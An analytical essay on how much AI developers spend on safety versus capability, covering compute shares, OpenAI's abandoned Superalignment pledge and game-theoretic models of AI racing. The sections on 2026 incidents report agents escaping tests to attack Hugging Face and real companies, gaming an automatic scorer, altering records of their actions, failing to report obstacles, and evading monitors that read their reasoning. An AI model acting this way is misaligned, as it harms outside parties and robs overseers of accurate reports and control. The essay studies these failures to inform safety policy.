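The known grants are small by the standards of the industry. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder in the field, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Britain gave its AI taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, an initial £100 million in 2023, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The institute also tests models and advises government, so only part of its budget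 is comparable with a research grant. These amounts all predate the growth of 2026 and are probably poor guides to what funders spend now.

By the rough conversion above, Anthropic's safety compute for a single quarter cost more than eight times that $40 million round. Most of the money for safety research may now come from inside the companies, which decide how to spend it. The source of the money matters as well as the amount, because academics and nonprofits can choose questions that a developer would rather not ask.

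### A third of the research budget

The best-known target comes from the same 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which would make that spending comparable to capability funding. The fraction reflects their judgment about priorities rather than a model of how much safety research the world needs.

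Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable with the one-third target, because the 6% is a share of compute and the target is a share of budgets, which also pay for staff. Suppose a developer spends 80 of every 100 research dollars on compute and 20 on staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute spending, or $4.80, and a quarter of the staff spending, or $5, its share of the budget is 9.8%. The developer would have to raise that share about 3.4 times to reach one third, compared with more than five times if safety's share of the whole budget were 6%. The staff figures are invented, and the real multiple could be higher or lower. The target also includes work on ethical use, such as reducing bias, which Anthropic may not count as safety research.

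If a developer did apply the target to compute, the result would depend heavily on growth. Josh You, whose figures appear in section 1, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending increases about fourfold each year. The table shows what happens if research compute starts at 100 units and grows at the same rate.

| | Total | Safety | Everything else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, safety at 6% | 100 | 6 | 94 | 88 |
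| Second year, safety still at 6% | 400 | 24 | 376 | 352 |
| Second year, safety at one third | 400 | 133 | 267 | 133 |

If safety's share of compute stays constant, safety researchers get four times as much compute as before, but the gap between safety and everything else also quadruples, from 88 units to 352. Someone who cares about the absolute amount of safety research will see rapid progress in this row of the table, while someone who thinks safety has to keep up with capability will see an unchanged share and a wider absolute gap.

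If safety received one third of the compute in the second year, its share would be about 5.6 times what it was in the first year, and its compute about 22 times. Even then, the gap would be wider than in the first year. To hold it at 88 units, the developer would have to give safety 156 of the 400 units, or 39%. A team that suddenly received 22 times as much compute would also struggle to use it well. The next section discusses whether more resources would produce proportionally more safety.

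### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. It set up a team for this called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it seemed because it covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured "to date" in mid-2023. OpenAI's compute then grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the pledge covered only compute that was already running, it amounted to at most 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The amount would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. OpenAI did not publish a method for counting it.

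Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

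OpenAI did not formally withdraw the pledge. After US senators asked about it that summer, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original pledge was for research on one problem, whereas company-wide safety efforts could include testing products before release or running classifiers that block misuse. The 20% also now seemed to be a share of all OpenAI's compute, rather than of the compute secured by a certain date.

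The team that was supposed to receive the compute apparently did not get it, and the team no longer exists. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI has kept the looser version of its promise, because almost any large developer could meet it by defining safety broadly enough. Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable with either version, since it covers only research compute and leaves out classifiers.

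Dean and Larsen want companies to report how they use compute through a channel that punishes false statements, such as their financial disclosures. Anthropic's share sale offered a chance to try this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, commits the company to balancing its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This commitment states a legal purpose but doesn't set a budget. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), lists ten main takeaways, none of which is a figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety to sound like a normal company. If that is right, the company has reason to be cautious about telling investors that it devotes a higher proportion of its spending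 to safety, even if it would like to.

### Why a ratio of 1 to 10,000 misleads

Campaigners sometimes say that the world spends $10,000 on making AI more powerful for every dollar it spends on making it safe. Ratios like this usually divide safety grants by some total for AI investment, and they are easy to produce. For example, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a hypothetical $80 million in annual safety grants would be one ten-thousandth of that.

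The two amounts are not closely comparable. The commitments are promises to pay over several years, while the grants cover one year. Much of the compute will go to answering customers' questions, which does not make the next model more capable. The grants also exclude what Anthropic and its rivals spend on safety themselves. By the rough estimate above, Anthropic alone spent about $350 million on compute for safety in one quarter.

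Totals for the whole AI industry are even less useful for this comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half. Companies and governments doing other things with AI used the rest. A bank that buys chips to detect fraud adds to AI investment, but it doesn't create a need for more research into whether frontier models might deceive their developers.

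The people who use these ratios are right that safety gets much less than capability, and the better figures also show this. A fair comparison is between safety research and other research at the same developer, in the same unit and over the same period. For Anthropic's week in July, the ratio of safety research to other research was about 1 to 16.

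## The argument that safety work lags capability

A developer can spend 16 times as much on other research as on safety research without safety falling behind. To show that it is falling behind takes an argument with several steps. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, gave an early version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI capability is growing fast.
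2. More capable systems need more safety work, and gains in capability do not supply it automatically.
3. Safety methods are improving more slowly than the need for them.
4. More resources or more time would narrow the gap.
5. So developers should move resources to safety, or slow the growth of capability.

To support the first step, Bengio and colleagues cited investment in training the leading models, which was tripling every year. On the second, they wrote that the technical problems are "unlikely to resolve automatically as AI systems get more capable". They were more cautious about the fourth step. They thought more work might well bring progress, because researchers had done comparatively little on many of these problems, but they did not know whether technical research could solve them in time.

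### A lag in spending and a lag in results

Bengio and colleagues quantified the lag by safety's small share of AI publications, which measures effort. A household spends far less on smoke alarms than on cooking, but that doesn't show it is neglecting the risk of fire. Safety research might likewise need only a small budget if the problems turned out to be easy or the methods cheap.

The claim that safety work lags capability can be about spending or results. A lag in spending means that safety's share of resources is shrinking, or is too small to begin with. A lag in results means that people's ability to control and check AI models is falling further behind what the models can do. The size of the safety budget alone doesn't show whether there is a lag in results.

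The claim that safety is falling behind in spending would be wrong if several developers reported their spending for some years under one fixed definition and safety's share rose. The claim about results would be doubtful if each new generation of models misbehaved less in situations that nobody had trained or tested it for, if tests before release predicted the problems that later appeared, and if monitors caught misbehavior as it happened. Little good data exists on spending over time, but a lot of evidence on results appeared in 2026.

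### How fast capability is growing

Pretraining loss, one candidate measure of capability, reflects how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

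The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. Assuming it is a natural logarithm, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

This may not mean that AI accelerated sevenfold. The pseudonymous writer gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of research then produced results in one model around March 2026. If so, the break is mostly catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

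Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's models barely improved on loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two models had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. If loss missed most of the progress before 2026, using it to compare progress with those years exaggerates the speed-up. METR has found no matching break in two broader capability indices, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

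Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate up to October, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

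METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the report. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that this was a one-time jump. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later. Epoch AI also dates the acceleration to reasoning models, but found no acceleration on one of the four measures it tried.

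This dispute is about acceleration, but the argument only needs capability to be growing fast. METR's best-known chart showed the length of software tasks that models can complete doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated that work in November and added that capabilities are getting harder to measure. DeepMind's steady rate is therefore no objection to the argument's first step, and is more relevant to how much time safety researchers have.

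### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of them possibly unsolvable. Many copies of the models ran at once as agents, which act on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. They also altered records of what they had done.

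The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory", Defense One (2026) reported. OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

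OpenAI stressed that the models had been running without the safeguards it puts on its products. It said the ChatGPT setup can reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk depends on the original rate. If a model did something like this in a hypothetical one run out of 1,000, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten cases in every million runs.

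Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. In each, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security vendor's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

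Anthropic first described these as closer to operational failures. In its fuller September assessment, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated. It found no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs.

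### Whether safety comes with capability

It is reasonable to hope that smarter models will behave better, since a model that understands people well should also understand what they want. Some results from 2026 fit that hope. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

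These improvements do not look automatic, though. Pachocki credits advances that OpenAI had long been working on. Anthropic tentatively credits changes to its training, and it found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on alignment. The company had planned to release it in October but shelved it in September because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If alignment improved automatically with capability, the successor to a better-aligned model should not have had these problems.

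The need for safety work can also grow while models' behavior improves. If the rate of harmful actions falls from 80% to 30%, it falls by a factor of about 2.7. But if each harmful action by the newer model did three times as much damage, the expected damage would still rise. The threefold figure is hypothetical, and simulated rates may not carry over to the real world, but Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm that is no better aligned rests on the same reasoning.

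A more fundamental objection is that safety and capability can't be separated in this way. Pachocki says that progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and it could only start doing so once reasoning models existed. If most safety work depends on capability advances like this, a developer that slows its capability research will also delay progress on safety.

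Pachocki's own example shows the limits of the objection. He reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on the chain of thought, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. So an advance in capability made the method possible, and further advances are undermining it. Work that serves both safety and capability is also the most likely to get done anyway, because customers notice when a model follows instructions better but are less likely to notice a better method for catching a model that behaves well only under observation. The overlap is a good reason to be wary of a complete halt, but it doesn't show that the rest of safety research will get done without dedicated effort.

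### Whether safety methods are keeping up

The developers' safety methods did badly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers who were running the test. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its four incidents dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search had missed it. New monitors that Anthropic later tested, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too.

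Testing is less informative when models can recognize a test. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go undetected before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*). In Anthropic's incidents, the models instead mistook the real internet for a test. Both problems make a model's behavior in tests a less reliable guide to its behavior elsewhere.

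Other evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents, and biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models. Alignment training failed on GPT-6.1 Astra, but testing found the problem and OpenAI shelved the model because of it.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be the most relevant case. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. A stronger model with roughly unchanged alignment scores is about what one would expect if safety results lagged capability. But this is one case, and the tests may be too coarse to detect an improvement.

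Two other kinds of evidence deserve less weight. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in December 2025, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The index grades companies' practices and disclosures, not whether their methods work, and the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In 2026, a year after its first report of this kind, Anthropic described four new alignment failures in simulations, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. Researchers who look for failures tend to find some, so a longer list doesn't show that models are getting worse.

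The hardest step in the argument is establishing that safety methods lag behind the need for them, because nobody has a common scale for measuring the two. The evidence that models are becoming harder to check seems strong, and developers still learn of some serious failures long after they happen. It is less clear whether models' behavior is improving too slowly for their growing power. Pachocki, who has seen much more of the evidence than outsiders, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

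### Whether more money or time would help

Even if results are lagging, extra resources might not close the gap. Good safety researchers are scarce, and a sudden large increase in funding might mostly raise their salaries. But McAleese's estimates show the number of technical staff doubling in three years, so the field can grow, though not immediately. A shortage of people is also a stronger argument for allowing more time than for leaving things as they are.

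Some of the most useful safety work doesn't require rare talent. Isolating test environments from the internet is ordinary engineering. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. More money and compute can expand this kind of work. The finding that extra alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning is some direct evidence that more effort helps, though it doesn't establish how much would be enough.

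AI may soon do much of the safety research itself, and OpenAI is betting on this. Pachocki wants to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. If that succeeds, the safety research people do today could matter little, and slowing capability might delay the tools that safety researchers need.

So far, AI seems better suited to capability research than to safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models are stronger where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Much capability research can be checked this way, while safety research often requires judgment about what to test and what a result means. If AI made capability research three times as fast and safety research one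 and a half times as fast, the gap would widen even though both had sped up. This could change quickly, since models can improve a lot in a few months.

A developer that relies on AI to align AI also has to know that the system doing the aligning is honest, and the monitor's misplaced trust in Mythos 5 is a warning. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack tested whether good AI would keep bad AI in check, and that good AI fell short. One incident cannot settle that, particularly when better monitoring might have raised the alarm sooner. If automated safety research does start to work well, moving compute to safety would achieve more than it does now, because that research will run on compute.

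Another objection is that people learn more from building and using AI systems than from waiting. The incidents partly support this, because nobody could have studied them in the models of 2023. But they came from internal tests, so developers can learn this way without releasing anything. Developers also need time to learn from an incident after it happens. Between the January incident and its discovery in August, Anthropic released Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. By September, it still had not examined that incident as closely as the other three. A slower pace would give developers a better chance to apply the lessons of one model before they train the next.

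### Moving resources or slowing down

The two remedies in the conclusion depend on different assumptions. Moving resources to safety makes sense if more money and compute would produce useful safety work. Slowing capability development makes sense if safety work also needs time that money can't buy, and if the delay wouldn't do more harm than good. Someone could easily accept the first remedy and reject the second.

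Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure from other AI, but he doesn't think this justifies racing forward at all costs. Developers can meet part of that need with the models they already have, using them to fix weak systems while holding back the next ones. Defenders' access to models can be a bigger obstacle than the models' capability. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to investigate the attack with OpenAI's tools, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

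Pachocki has also proposed a way to slow AI development only when safety work lags behind. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response, describes a system in which developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for something similar, rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed.

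Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss for this. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The safety half of the rule looks even harder. Loss at least gives developers a measure of capability, though an incomplete one. The obvious way for a developer to show that it had met the monitoring standard is to use its own tests and monitors, but those failed in the summer of 2026.

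## Whether competition makes developers neglect safety

Common limits like those Kaplan describes would bind every developer. Developers say they need such limits because each would like to be more careful but can't do so alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

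Executives have a reason to blame rivals for their own speed, even if they don't believe that explanation, because it excuses them. Economists and others have therefore built models to test whether the explanation is logically consistent. A model can show under what conditions rational companies would neglect safety, but not whether real companies face those conditions.

### Cutting corners to win

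Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), later published in *AI & Society* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, regardless of the losers' precautions, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

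A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is that its AI becomes riskier by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with n teams is one time in n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

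s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams each choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. A team with four rivals gains as much from reducing safety as a team with one, but it is less likely to win, and only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

Information can also raise the danger. If all the teams know each other's capability, the leader cuts its precautions as far as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up. With µ and e at 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability, so it takes the biggest risks when a rival is close behind. For two teams the average gap is one third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

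These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, two uninformed teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, though for five teams it is still 60%. Doubling µ, so that skill counts for more than risk-taking, also removes the danger for two teams. An enmity of 1 seems extreme for companies whose leaders say they would welcome a joint pause. The scoring rule assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which isn't true of safety work that makes a model more useful. The model is better evidence of which conditions make a race dangerous than of how dangerous the current race is.

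### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

A simpler game shows what it might take to stop a race. Two companies each choose once whether to pace or race. The payoffs below cover everything a company cares about, including its own survival. Company A's payoff is listed first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A does better by pacing too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B races, A does better by racing, getting 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both pace and one where both race, because in each case neither company can gain by switching on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare for himself.

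A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pace. If that probability is p, pacing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is therefore better when p is above 50%. At 60%, for example, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing, and if B races, A also gets one point more by racing. The same is true for B, so both companies race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced.

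In the stag hunt, if inspectors can convince each company that the other is pacing, both will want to pace without any threat of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that is certain its rival is pacing still gains by racing, so inspection alone achieves nothing. An authority that can detect and punish racing has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing would cut the lone racer's payoff to 3 and leave two racers with 0 each, making pacing the better choice for each company whatever its rival does.

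Assurance can also be hard to provide. Suppose the lone pacer in the original game loses its business for good and gets −5 instead of 1. The game is still a stag hunt, but a company should now pace only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its rival will too.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argue for the stag hunt reading of competition, both among the companies and between the United States and China. They reason that each racer gains more from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. They propose verification, with a global citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides believe. They doubt that a rival could be reassured by evaluators whom the labs bring in and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon take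 the opposite view in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND.

The disagreement is about whether a company does better by racing while its rival slows down or by slowing down too. Nobody has measured this. Hassabis and Amodei's statements at Davos fit a stag hunt, in which each company would prefer to slow down if its rival did, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to slow down.

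Companies act on the payoffs they expect, which could be wrong. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that the case for racing underestimates the risks and overestimates the private benefits. If a company thinks it will get 5 by racing alone when it would get 3, it will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Better evidence about the risks might then partly substitute for a penalty in discouraging it from racing.

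### Companies that can watch and respond

Real companies repeatedly decide how fast to develop AI, and can react to each other's decisions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α, and fall with its rival's at a lower rate β.

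The result depends on the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, both patterns are stable, much as in the stag hunt. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because it lowers both cutoffs. If α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half of top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine tenths of top speed.

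When the risk is low, the firms aren't trapped in a race, because they earn more if they all race than if they all slow down. But they count only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If new capabilities become visible only at deployment, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. The longer this delay, the more the firm gains by cheating. At intermediate risk, pacing may be sustainable only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress before deployment.

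This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information raises the danger, but in their model teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other. Knowing that a rival is close therefore only encourages the leader to cut corners. In the newer model, a firm that learns a rival is cheating can respond, and expecting that response discourages firms from cheating. Evaluators might get most of the benefit by confirming that each company is keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing who is ahead.

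Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop at once, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop, though very fast detection restores the agreement.

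### What one company can achieve alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a calibrated model to estimate how much one careful company would achieve. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each puts half its compute into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

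If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of the one the common rule achieves. The common rule is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of compute for capability research. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win.

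David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion with a model in which two players compete to deploy first. A catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it, so the risk cancels out of their decisions and a worse catastrophe doesn't deter them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough risk stops permanent racing. The difference seems to be whether a company's restraint makes a disaster less likely. Restraint lowers the risk if the company is well ahead and its rivals are willing to follow its example, but does very little if a rival is about to take the same step anyway.

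Labs would still have some reason to neglect safety if competition ended. In Gan's model, labs move too fast partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Even labs that coordinated perfectly would ignore losses to people outside the industry. Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, under realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay large amounts to reduce even a small risk of extinction. A profit-seeking monopolist would have no reason to pay as much.

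### Who should pay for safety compute

Most of these models assume that safety competes with speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also includes the compute used to serve customers. In the baseline, a lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Extra compute for safety can therefore come from either capability research or serving customers.

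A developer can expand safety work by diverting resources from customers, which worsens their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Diverting resources from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability but also exposes people to the dangers of the current level for longer.

Whether safety compute should come from customers alone or also from capability research depends on whether customers can use the compute that capability research frees when the modeled period ends. If they can, they lose a lot with every month of delay, and taking safety compute from them at the start does less harm. If they can't, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up compute as well. The answer changes when customers' share of all compute after the period is 63.5%. That share would be 95% if customers could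 use everything that capability research frees and 45% if they could use none of it.

Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. If the split of compute stays constant and all the extra safety compute comes from customer services, safety's share rises from 5% to almost 15%. Using more of the safety compute early works better, because the knowledge gained also protects against the dangers of later models. The modeled risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with the lower starting risk. Also cutting capability research reduces the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

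A company in a race might find this attractive, because it could do much more safety research without falling behind in capability. But the model contains one regulated lab and no prices. It leaves out the possibility that customers would move to a competitor whose service had not got worse.

The numbers depend on assumptions. The 50/5/45 split is assumed, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a reduction that is also the project's judgment. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, which is much of what people disagree about. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, as Gan acknowledges.

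Whether customers or capability research should give up compute also depends on figures that outsiders know only roughly. The answer becomes capability research if that research starts with more than about 64% of compute, even if customers could use everything it later frees. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which would be above that threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, about 60% for research and training of all kinds, would be just below it.

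Gan's racing model has a similar limit. It can't reproduce the assumed speed of the race if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. Someone who accepts those estimates can still think competition harms safety, but can't use this model to estimate the size of the effect.

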